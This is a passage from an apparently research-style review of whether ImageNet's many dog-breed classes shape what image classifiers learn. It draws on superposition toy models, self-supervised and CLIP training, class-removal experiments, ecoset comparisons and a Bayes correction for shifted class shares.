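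On this account, the labels set a feature's importance, the photographs set its probability, and the width of the layer determines how low the product of the two can be before the network drops the feature. Minority collapse results from a similar trade-off in the last layer, but there the limit is on the size of the weights and features rather than the number of dimensions.

### Cat faces and car fronts

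GoogLeNet has units that look like the shared ones in these models. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. They considered whether cats and cars might share a visible property, but feature visualisation produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things.

They also traced how such a mixture arises. A unit in one middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no unit for cars alone, and the weights spread the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. The earlier layer had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixture is not a failure to separate them. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing frees units for other tasks, and that later layers can still distinguish the two because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

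A second experiment by Elhage and colleagues reproduces some of this pattern. They trained a network with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features of decreasing importance. When all the features were frequent, each unit handled one feature. As the features became rarer, units began to handle several, but those for the most important features tended to handle only one for longer. Many shared units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature. A count based on the most activating images would list such a unit only under its main feature. This could happen with the dog units that also carry the car signal.

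ImageNet has many classes of vehicles, so cars are common in its photographs. The car example therefore isn't evidence that rare objects share units more than frequent ones do.

### What the toy models leave out

The network of Elhage and colleagues reconstructs its own input without labels, and the researchers set the importance of each feature. In a classifier, a feature's importance depends on the labels and on which other features the network has already learned. A second detector for fur may add very little, while a detector for ear shape could become more useful once fur has narrowed the options down to dogs. The network of Scherlis and colleagues does more than reconstruct its input, but it outputs a single number rather than a choice between classes.

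The toy models also begin with a known list of features. Nobody has such a list for photographs, so we can't check whether a real layer stores more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their result applies to real networks. They think superposition itself probably does, but are much less sure about details such as the pentagons.

Some of the evidence usually cited for superposition, such as units that respond to several features, has other explanations. Two features can be stored at right angles in two dimensions but at an angle to the units, so both units respond to both features even though there is enough space. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which units came to respond to several things because of noise or a penalty during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes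 that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and that units with several meanings don't establish it. The same caution applies to image classifiers.

A model can also leave out features that are just as important as the ones it represents. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the toy model with all features equally important and finds that the best solution can still omit some, depending on the data and the width.

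### Predictions that differ

Both explanations predict that merging the dog breeds will weaken the features that separate them, so that result alone doesn't show whether space matters. Their predictions differ on what happens to other categories and whether the layer's width matters.

| Experiment | If only the labels' rewards matter | If space in the layer also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the breeds and keep all photographs | Features for umbrellas change little | Umbrellas and other rare categories gain space |
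| Widen the layer and keep the data | Dogs' share of the features stays about the same | Rarer features appear, and dogs' share falls |
| Remove most photographs of each breed, then train for longer | Dog features form late, in narrow and wide layers alike | Some dog features stay missing in a narrow layer but form in a wide one |

In the second experiment, researchers would have to search for features in combinations of units as well as in single units. Otherwise, an umbrella feature that moved from several shared units to its own unit would look like a new feature. The last experiment would work only if the remaining photographs were varied enough for the network to learn from.

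Zhou and colleagues found more detectors after widening AlexNet, as a shortage of space would predict. But the increase could also have come from wider layers starting with more random units from which detectors can develop, and the total doesn't show whether the new detectors were for rare objects. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition would disappear in large enough networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the required width and the method used to read the features back as the main questions of the theory.

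Most work on image networks has focused instead on finding or separating units shared by unrelated concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions studies from 2016 and 2020, besides the work on GoogLeNet, that found such units in vision networks. *PURE* (2024) splits a shared unit into "virtual" units according to which earlier parts of the network activate it. One of its examples is a unit that responds to both mazes and hairy dogs.

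*Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises two later studies. Hesse and colleagues rewired a trained convolutional network, without retraining it, to give separate channels to concepts that had shared one. Hollard and colleagues varied the narrow layers of small vision networks and found designs with less interference and better results on ImageNet. This second study comes closest to testing whether space is scarce in an image classifier. But according to that summary, neither study varied how often a category appears or how many classes it has, so neither tests whether the rarer categories are the ones that lose space.

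## Does the effect remain when a network is trained without class labels?

A self-supervised network trained on ImageNet-1k learns from the same 150,000 or so dog photographs as a supervised network, but without breed labels or even a label for "dog". Its dog features should be missing or much weaker if they depend on the labels, but should remain if a large number of dog photographs is enough.

### Every photograph as its own class

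Many self-supervised methods replace the labels with a matching task called *contrastive instance discrimination*. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it in two places, and the network has to match the two copies among copies of many other photographs. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *UniMoCo*, give the loss for a widely used version called MoCo. If *q* is the list of features for one copy and *k*⁺ the list for the other, the loss is

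$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(q \cdot k/\tau)}$$

The sum covers *k*⁺ and a store of features from other photographs. All the feature vectors have length 1, and *τ* is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the features of single photographs in place of class weights. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the store holds features from 65,536 photographs, so the network in effect chooses among more than 65,000 classes with one photograph each.

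Dogs are still a special case in this task. If the store has the same mix as ImageNet-1k, about 7,700 of its photographs show dogs and about 65 show umbrellas. A network that recognises both kinds of object but can't tell one dog from another or one umbrella from another would have a loss of log 7,700, or about 9.0, on a dog photograph and log 65, or about 4.2, on an umbrella photograph. With more dog photographs, the network can therefore reduce its loss more by telling dogs apart, much as it can with more breed labels in supervised training. But the loss doesn't favour breed over any other difference. Posture, lighting and background can all help to match the copies, and two photographs of pugs count as different classes.

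Without class labels, the network is trained to separate individual photographs instead of breeds, so class frequency is still not the only influence on what it learns.

### Detectors in self-supervised networks

Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to 12 self-supervised networks that predate MoCo. They had learned tasks such as reordering the pieces of a picture, colouring a grey photograph, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. All but one were versions of AlexNet. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and a network trained with scene labels had more unique detectors than any of them.

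The types of detectors seemed to depend on the task. The network that coloured grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, while the one that predicted sounds had some for objects and parts, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps to predict sounds. But several of these tasks need video or sound, which ImageNet doesn't have, so the networks differed in their training data as well as their labels.

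Dai and colleagues made a closer comparison by training ResNet-50s on ImageNet-1k with a contrastive loss and labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the photographs. The loss treated two photographs with the same known label as a match. The network trained without any labels is the ordinary MoCo network.

The last stage of the MoCo network had more units that counted as detectors than the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on all the labels with cross-entropy loss. Adding labels to the contrastive loss raised the number further. The number of *unique* detectors followed no clear trend and was highest with 10% of the labels.

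Detectors can therefore form without class labels. The poor results of the 12 earlier networks were probably due more to their tasks or design than to the lack of labels. But with the same contrastive loss, the network trained with all the labels had more detectors than the one trained with none.

These totals don't show how many of the units detect dogs.

### Adding one label for all dogs

Xu and colleagues measured how well features separate the fine classes. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with MoCo, with 11 coarse labels such as "dog", or with both losses added together. For comparison, they used a network trained on the thousand fine labels.

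They then found the photograph whose features were most similar to those of a given photograph, and checked whether both belonged to the same fine class. They also trained a linear probe on each network's features to predict which of the thousand classes a photograph belonged to.

| Training | Most similar photograph has the same fine class | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 11 coarse labels | 21.1% | 60.4% |
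| MoCo, no labels | 42.8% | 67.5% |
| MoCo and 11 coarse labels | 51.4% | 70.4% |
| 1,000 fine labels | 66.4% | 76.2% |

Dogs made up about 12% of the photographs in every row. On both measures, the network trained with coarse labels did worse than the one trained without labels. A single label for dogs rewards the network for treating them alike, while MoCo rewards it for telling them apart. Xu and colleagues suggest that MoCo by itself also learns many patterns unrelated to the classes, and that the coarse labels help filter these out. This would explain why the combination did better than either method alone.

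The gap between MoCo and the network trained on fine labels is 23.6 points in the first column but only 8.7 with the probe. MoCo's features evidently contain much of the information about fine classes, but other differences between photographs obscure it until a probe learns which features to use. Even the network trained on coarse labels retained a good deal of fine detail. It scores 21.1% in the first column, while a network that always found the right coarse category and then guessed among its fine classes would score 1.1%.

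Training with coarse labels sometimes works better than training without labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 coarse classes of five fine classes each, a network trained with coarse labels scored 37.1% on the same kind of test, while one trained to treat each photograph as its own class scored 13.6%. Guessing at random among the five fine classes in the correct coarse class would score 20%. On thousands of eBay products grouped under 12 coarse labels, training without labels did better again, by 25.5% to 21.8%. Coarse labels seem to do worst when each one covers many fine classes, as "dog" does in ImageNet.

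In another test on CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues combined the coarse labels with a version of the matching task that compared each photograph only with others in its own coarse class. This scored 56.6%, almost as high as the 57.0% from comparing each photograph with all the others. The network therefore learned fine detail mostly by telling similar things apart, which fits the idea that many dog photographs would on their own lead a network to distinguish between dogs.

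But a network can also learn fine detail without comparing photographs with each other. In *Grafit*, Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the 127 merged ImageNet labels from Huh and colleagues' experiments, with an added loss that makes the features of two copies of a photograph similar but doesn't push other photographs away. They then classified new photographs into the thousand fine classes by their nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 54.7% for a network trained on the coarse labels in the usual way. A third network, similar to theirs but without the added loss, reached 55.4%, so most of the gain came from that loss and can't be explained by the number of other dogs in the comparison.

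### Rare classes and rare patterns

All these comparisons used the same dog photographs. Other researchers varied the number of images per class and trained networks with and without labels. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) compares training on a long-tailed version of ImageNet with training on a balanced version of the same total size. MoCo, which trains without labels, lost only 0.71 points of accuracy on the long-tailed version. Supervised training lost more, and its accuracy rose on classes with many images but fell on classes with few.

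Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, with the largest classes up to 400 times the size of the smallest. They also fine-tuned MoCo networks to recognise types of bird, car, aircraft and pet. Average accuracy was 80.3% for networks first trained on long-tailed ImageNet and 80.2% for those first trained on a balanced set of the same size.

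Their explanation is that a supervised network learns from the frequent classes only what helps predict their labels, while a self-supervised network also learns other patterns, some of which help with rare classes. They tested this with pictures made of two halves. In five frequent classes, with 5,000 pictures each, the left half determined the label and the right half came from a random photograph. In five rare classes, with 10 pictures each, the left half was blank and the right half determined the label.

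A linear classifier trained on the frozen features, using 25,000 pictures from the rare classes, was right 44.3% of the time with supervised features and 70.1% with features from SimCLR, another contrastive method. A supervised network trained only on the 50 rare pictures scored 36.5%, about the same as one with random weights, so the useful features must have come from the frequent classes. In line with these results, maps of the regions that affected the features showed that the supervised network responded mainly to the left half of the picture and SimCLR to both halves.

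Frequency can still matter without labels, as a simplified model in the same paper helps to show. The network multiplies an image *x* by a matrix *W* to get *m* features, and training lowers

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[(W(x+\xi))^\top W(x+\xi')\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W^\top W\rVert_F^2$$

where *ξ* and *ξ′* are random changes to the image. Apart from a constant, this equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W^\top W - \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\rVert_F^2$$

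so the best *W* keeps the *m* directions in which the images have the largest mean square. Suppose the images contain several patterns that are at right angles to each other and never appear together. A pattern that appears in a fraction *p* of the images with strength *a* then contributes *pa*², and the network keeps the *m* patterns for which this is largest. A pattern in 0.1% of images would have to be about 11 times as strong as one in 12% to contribute as much.

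This resembles the rule from the toy models of superposition, except that the strength of the pattern replaces the importance of a feature, and labels play no part. The relevant frequency is how often a pattern appears across all the images, so fur and snouts can remain common even when most photographs of a rare dog breed are removed.

If the large and small classes in long-tailed ImageNet are spread evenly over the categories, dogs still make up about 12% of the images. Experiments with this dataset therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a category's share of the training images. A better test would remove most of the dog images from the training data.

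Some self-supervised methods tolerate uneven data less well than MoCo. DINO, for example, compares each photograph with a set of learned *prototypes*, which act somewhat like a classifier's weights for each class. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained DINO on LAIONet, a very uneven set of web photographs matched to ImageNet's classes. On 11 of 12 transfer tasks, this network did worse than a DINO network trained on ImageNet.

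Using only a random 16,384 of the 65,536 prototypes at each step closed most of the gap. A network with just 16,384 prototypes in total did notably worse, so the benefit came from drawing a new selection at each step. The photographs were the same in each case, so some of the harm from the uneven data came through the training method.

### Concept frequency in captions and images

Image-text models such as CLIP fall between training with class labels and training without them. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, but its training captions name many of the things in the photographs. It can classify a photograph *zero-shot*, meaning without further training, by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a pug", and picking the most similar phrase.

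In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how a concept's frequency in the training data relates to performance. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted them in five training sets, the largest with about 400 million image-caption pairs. They searched the captions for each concept after reducing words to their basic forms, and used a separate model to tag what each image shows. They counted a pair only if both its image and its caption contained the concept.

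Across ten CLIP models, zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency *f*:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 gives about the same gain as going from 100,000 to a million. A similar relationship held for 24 models that generate images from text, and when the researchers counted only captions or only images.

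Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on frequent concepts only because the training set contains near-copies of their test images. From a set of 200 million training images, they removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets and trained again. Accuracy fell a lot, but the relationship between concept frequency and accuracy remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

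Forty CLIP models were tested on a set built from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for the larger models.

These results show that frequency predicts accuracy, but not that it causes the whole difference in accuracy between common and rare concepts. Rare concepts may be harder to recognise, since telling a wormsnake from other snakes requires finer detail than telling a snake from a dog. A CLIP model may also have a feature for an animal but not connect it to the right word, which would make its zero-shot accuracy for that animal low.

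### Why CLIP tolerates uneven data

Wen and colleagues compared how often each ImageNet class appears in the training data with how accurately models recognise it. The correlation was weaker for CLIP than for supervised classifiers, and it shrank further with more training data. How often CLIP predicted a class had almost no correlation with the frequency of that class.

To find out why, Wen and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with both supervised learning and CLIP on ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions. One difference is the number of classes that compete at each step. A supervised network always scores an image against all 1,000 classes, while a CLIP batch of 1,024 pairs contained about 600. When the supervised network was given a smaller random selection of classes at each step, its predictions favoured frequent classes much less, and about 100 classes at a time worked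 best. The network became about as robust as a CLIP network trained on captions that contained little more than the class name.

The gradient of the loss suggests how this helps. Every image of another class pushes a rare class's score down, and only the rare class's own images push it up. If the class has one image in 10,000, its score is pushed down 9,999 times for every push up. If each image's class is compared with only 99 classes chosen at random from the other 999, the number of pushes down falls to about 991.

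More descriptive captions and more data also improved both CLIP's accuracy and its tolerance of uneven data. Training on concepts outside the thousand classes helped CLIP too, but a supervised network would need extra labels to use those concepts. Web data was not an advantage in itself, because its extreme imbalance made the models more biased.

This tolerance has limits. When Wen and colleagues cut some classes to a single image, a CLIP network trained from scratch also failed on them. It did much better when its text encoder, the part that processes captions, had already been trained on a larger dataset. In a supervised network whose rare classes had no training images, the last-layer weights for those classes collapsed together, much like the minority collapse described earlier. Replacing the weights with fixed ones from CLIP barely helped until the researchers also limited the number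 of competing classes. The problem was therefore in the features as well as the last layer.

Udandarao and colleagues average concepts of similar frequency in their plots, while Wen and colleagues correlate individual classes, so the two studies of CLIP may seem to disagree about how much frequency matters. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in frequency, but has a standard deviation of 25 points among concepts of the same frequency. If the base-10 logarithm of frequency has a standard deviation of 0.7, the correlation across concepts is only about 0.27. Averages over a hundred concepts of similar frequency would still fall close to a straight line.

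### Frequency and CLIP's features

Wen and colleagues also found that, in CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million image-text pairs, the features of low-accuracy classes were poorly separated from those of most other classes. In models trained on at least 400 million pairs, these classes were confused only with their nearest neighbours. Class frequency had little correlation with how well the image features separated the classes. The correlation was stronger in the text encoder, where frequent classes were packed more densely than rare ones. Some of the effect of frequency on zero-shot accuracy may therefore come from how CLIP represents words.

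Newer models might let researchers count the features for each category and compare that number with the category's frequency in the training data. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP in which researchers can name each feature by the words that activate it most, from a list of 98,619. One feature responds to dogs in photographs, in logos and as written words. Researchers would still have to check the images as well as the names, since the model also has a feature for the dog rose, a flower. The paper examines what the features mean but doesn't test whether frequent concepts have more of them.

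### What is left without labels

The disadvantage of being a small class mostly disappears in MoCo and shrinks in CLIP, so much of it seems to come from supervised training, in which all the classes compete for every image. The effect of a concept's frequency in the data is more likely to remain without class labels. It follows from the simplified model of self-supervised learning, and CLIP's accuracy is consistent with it. However, none of these studies changed the frequency of a single concept and retrained the network.

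A network trained without labels can still learn much of what separates the thousand classes, but fine-grained labels make this information much easier to use. It remains unclear whether a MoCo network has as many dog units as a supervised one. Checking would take little work, since Dai and colleagues report that Network Dissection can analyze a ResNet-50 in less than an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

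## Does a surplus of one category help or harm recognition of the others?

A network with many dog features might recognise wolves and cats better, because those animals also have fur and snouts. It might recognise umbrellas worse, if dog features take up space that umbrella features need in the same layer. Experiments that add or remove whole groups of classes give firmer evidence for the benefit to similar classes than for the harm to unrelated ones.

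### Splitting ImageNet in half

Huh and colleagues tested whether a network recognises a set of classes better when it is also trained on other classes. They split ImageNet's thousand classes into sets of 522 and 478, then trained one AlexNet on one of the sets and a second on all thousand classes. They retrained only the last layer of the second network on the first network's set, and compared the two networks' accuracy on that set.

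With the classes split at random, the full network did better on both parts. A random split puts about 60 dog breeds in each part, so a network that has to recognise huskies can also learn from photographs of poodles.

Another split put classes with a common ancestor at depth four of the WordNet hierarchy in the same part. One part had 522 classes, mostly inanimate objects, and the other had 478, mostly living things. This split reversed the result, and on each part, a network trained only on that part beat the full network.

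The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full network, since only its last layer was adjusted to the part being tested. But it had the same disadvantage with the random split and still performed better, so the result must depend on how closely the added classes resemble the others.

When Huh and colleagues trained all the layers for much longer (420,000 steps), the inanimate classes did benefit from earlier training on living things, but the living things still did not benefit from earlier training on the inanimate classes. They suggest this is because photographs of buildings or clothing often contain people, while photographs of living things seldom contain buildings or clothing.

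The living things presumably included all 118 dog breeds, which would make up only a quarter of those classes, so the harm to inanimate classes can't be attributed to dogs in particular. The later recovery also doesn't show that the network always had enough capacity, because retraining every layer lets a network replace features it no longer needs.

### Leaving classes out

The network that Huh and colleagues pretrained without PASCAL's kinds of object did almost as well on PASCAL as one pretrained on all the classes (57.8 against 58.3). They consider the loss insignificant, though repeated fine-tuning runs varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. If the 229 classes they removed included every dog breed, the network achieved this score without a surplus of dogs. A network pretrained on Places scored only 53.8. For this task, photographs of other objects were a good substitute for photographs of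 the same objects, and a much better one than photographs of scenes.

Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Factors in Finetuning Deep Model for Object Detection with Long-tail Distribution*, left out classes from ImageNet's object detection dataset, which has 200 everyday classes, including a single class for dogs. The classes differ greatly in size. One part of the training data has boxes around 6,007 people and 2,142 dogs, but only 16 hamsters.

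They took a GoogLeNet pretrained on a thousand classes and fine-tuned it on some or all of the 200 classes. They then trained a separate simple classifier on the resulting features for each of the 200 classes, always with the full data, so leaving out a class affected only the fine-tuning of the features. The scores are mean average precision over all 200 classes, including any left out of fine-tuning.

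| Classes used in fine-tuning | Share of object boxes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100% | 40.3 |
| The 150 with the most boxes | 91.2% | 40.1 |
| The 150 with the fewest boxes | 37.6% | 39.7 |
| The 50 with the most boxes | 62.4% | 37.9 |
| The 50 with the fewest boxes | 8.8% | 37.2 |
| All 200, boxes chosen at random | 6.25% | 38.6 |
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 33.0 |

Leaving out the 50 rarest classes lowered the overall score by 0.2 points. Even if those 50 classes accounted for the whole drop, they would lose only 0.8 points each on average, so features tuned on the common classes also worked for the rare ones. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a dog feature that helps describe a tiger. But pretraining had already given the network general features, so the result is weak evidence about a network that has never seen the rare classes.

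The table also suggests that much of a surplus is redundant. A random 6.25% of the boxes, spread over all 200 classes, gave better features than the 50 most common classes, which had ten times as many boxes. Leaving out those 50 classes removed almost two thirds of the boxes but lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

The surplus also did some harm, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to the larger total gradient from classes with many boxes. Five runs of the ordinary procedure scored 40.3 or 40.4. Limiting every class to 3,000 boxes raised the score to 40.5, even though it discarded about 40% of the data. Keeping all the boxes but drawing equally from every class at each step raised it to 40.7. The gain is small but probably real, given how little the ordinary runs varied.

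The researchers gained more by giving similar classes their own network. They sorted the 200 classes into four groups and fine-tuned a separate network for each. Random groups lowered the score by 1.1 points, while visually similar groups raised it by about 1.0. With 18 groups in a hierarchy, the score reached 45.0. This may be because specialised networks learn more features of each class. In images generated from the networks, the one for all 200 classes represented mainly the heads of rabbits and squirrels, while a more specialised one also represented the rabbit's body and the squirrel's tail.

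The specialised networks scored 41.3 when they were first fine-tuned on all 200 classes, compared with 38.9 for four networks fine-tuned directly from the pretrained one. Unrelated classes can therefore help a network form general features, even if it later does better by concentrating on classes that look alike.

### Confusion among breeds

Having more classes in the crowded category also creates more chances for error within it. When an ImageNet network misclassifies a mammal, it tends to choose another mammal, and a network with 118 dog breed labels can confuse breeds that a network with a single dog label would not have to distinguish.

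In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on altered crops of one photograph of a city, without showing it any ImageNet photographs. For each crop, it learned to reproduce the class probabilities given by an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, a technique called *distillation*. The ResNet-50 reached 66.2% accuracy on ImageNet, only about three points below the ResNet-18.

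The loss in accuracy was much larger for some classes, reaching 20 to 34 points in the ten where the student fell furthest behind the teacher. Eight of these are dog breeds, including the golden retriever and several terriers. The other two are the mountain bike and the dhole, a wild species that Asano and Saeed count as a ninth breed. Ten classes chosen at random would include about one breed.

Class frequency doesn't explain this, since Asano and Saeed found no relationship between how often a class was the teacher's top answer for the crops and the student's accuracy on that class. They suggest that one photograph lacks the patterns needed to tell such similar classes apart. The photograph did contain enough for coarser concepts, since an image generated to activate the student's "panda" output clearly resembled a panda.

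This is an extreme test. GoogLeNet, which was trained on the real photographs, made few of its errors on fine-grained classes. The student's results show which distinctions a classifier loses first when its training images are poor.

Splitting dogs into many breeds can also affect a user who doesn't care about breeds. Suppose a photograph shows a spaniel under an umbrella, and the network gives 15% to each of four spaniel breeds and 30% to "umbrella". The most probable class is "umbrella", even though the four breeds total 60%. A user who only wants to know whether there is a dog should add up the breed probabilities before choosing an answer.

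### A dataset with one class for dogs

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, changed the whole mixture of categories. Their dataset, ecoset, has 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes, chosen for their importance to people. They ranked English nouns by an index that combines how often a word occurs in film and television subtitles with how concrete people judge it to be:

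$$\mathrm{FCI} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{word frequency}}{\text{highest frequency}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{concreteness}}{\text{highest concreteness}}$$

Ecoset's classes come from the 3,500 nouns with the highest index. To become a class, a noun had to name something at the everyday level, such as "dog" rather than "terrier" or "animal", and have at least 700 available photographs. There are also classes for men, women and children. About 94% of the photographs come from the full ImageNet collection, but only 12.7% are also in ImageNet-1k.

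Mehrer and colleagues weighted the loss to offset differences in class size in ecoset. If this made every class count equally, dogs had 1/565 of the weight, or about 0.2%, compared with about 12% in ImageNet-1k. Animate things made up 19% of ecoset and 39% of ImageNet-1k.

The researchers trained ten AlexNets on each dataset, and ten copies of vNet, a network whose layers they had modelled on areas of the human visual system. They compared these networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. For every pair of photographs *i* and *j*, they calculated how different the responses **a** were:

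$$d_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}_j)$$

Researchers measured the distances between photographs twice, once using the activations of a network layer and once using the activity in higher visual areas of the brain, then measured how well the two sets of distances agreed. A high score means that photographs that produce similar activations in the network also tend to produce similar activity in the brain. A high score doesn't require individual units to match individual brain cells.

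In the last layers, the networks trained on ecoset agreed better with the brain data than those trained on ImageNet. They accounted for up to 17 percentage points more of the explainable variation in scans of five people who saw 1,200 photographs, and up to 12 points more in scans of 15 people who saw 92 objects. They also agreed better with how people arranged the 92 objects by similarity. Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest. The ImageNet networks did better in some earlier layers of AlexNet.

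A control experiment compared vNets trained on 565 random ImageNet classes with vNets trained on ecoset, with class sizes matched, to check whether the number of classes or images explained ecoset's advantage. The advantage remained. But 565 random ImageNet classes would still include about 67 dog breeds, so the advantage could come from ecoset's different mixture of categories or from its coarser labels.

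The improvement was largest for people and animals, even though they make up a smaller share of ecoset. So a larger share of animal photographs doesn't necessarily make a network's representation of animals more like a person's. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that the choice of categories and the everyday level of the labels may matter more.

They also counted units that responded more strongly to faces than to places. In the deepest layers, training on ecoset instead of ImageNet raised the share of such units from 9.3% to 12.2% in AlexNet and from 4.3% to 6.9% in vNet. Ecoset has no class for faces, but its classes for people make faces more common in the training images and more useful for classifying them. Some of these units may not be specific to faces, since a unit that responds to skin or to heads of any kind could also meet the criterion.

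AlexNet was more accurate on ecoset (63.8%) than on ImageNet (58.1%), but the tasks differ. Ecoset has 565 everyday classes, while ImageNet has a thousand, many of them dog breeds. These experiments therefore don't show that a smaller share of dogs improves recognition of other things.

### Is it the mixture or the labels?

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* describes networks trained on ImageNet's photographs with very broad labels, so dogs kept their 12% share of the images. With as few as eight classes, these networks matched or exceeded a thousand-class network in similarity to human brain scans and to recordings from macaques. Coarser labels alone can therefore produce the kind of benefit that Mehrer and colleagues found. But the labels must follow meaningful differences, because networks trained on classes based on raw pixel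 values resembled the brain less than an untrained network did.

Larger and more varied training data may also help. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) cites work by Muttenthaler and colleagues in which models trained on such data, or on images paired with text, matched human similarity judgments better than supervised networks trained on ImageNet did. But such models can differ from ImageNet networks in the amount of data and the training task as well as the mixture of categories.

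Other tests found little or no advantage in replacing ImageNet's mix of categories. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* found that AlexNets trained on ecoset and AlexNets trained on ImageNet formed very similar representations of objects that look like animals. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compared two network designs trained on ImageNet, scene photographs, CLIP's image-text pairs or 3.5 billion Instagram images. The networks trained on ImageNet predicted the responses of neurons best, despite the dataset's many dog images, but the comparison did not include ecoset.

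Ecoset is weak evidence that a surplus of dogs in the training data harms a network. Its results were mixed, its benefits were modest, and it changed the categories, the photographs and the specificity of the labels at the same time.

### When the surplus matters in use

The surplus matters most when someone uses a trained network's features without changing them, for example to search for similar photographs or to train a new last layer. Huh and colleagues found that unrelated classes did harm when only the last layer was retrained, and that training all the layers for a long time removed part of that harm.

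Ouyang and colleagues measured how much of GoogLeNet has to change during fine-tuning. Freezing the earliest layers did not affect the score, and freezing eight of the eleven modules (groups of layers) lowered the score by 0.7 points. Freezing all eleven lowered it by 7.3 points. The later modules matter most here, and what their units detect also depends most on the training set.

Fine-tuning on 1% of the training boxes, about 34 per class, recovered only a third of those 7.3 points, so dog features could remain a disadvantage when a new task has little data and is unrelated to animals. Some dog units may remain even when accuracy recovers, since more than half of AlexNet's units kept their concept when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet-trained network on Places.

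The dogs' share also matters when someone uses the original classifier on images with a different mixture. If *π* is the share of dogs in training and *π′* their share in use, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds of a dog as

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

where *p* is the total probability that the network gives to dogs. Suppose dogs made up 12% of the training images but make up 1% of the images in use. A probability of 50% should then fall to about 7%, and one of 95% to about 58%. The correction assumes that the network's probabilities were accurate on its original mixture and that the dogs and other objects look much as they did in training. Fine-tuning on images with the new mixture makes it unnecessary, because the network then learns the new share of dogs.
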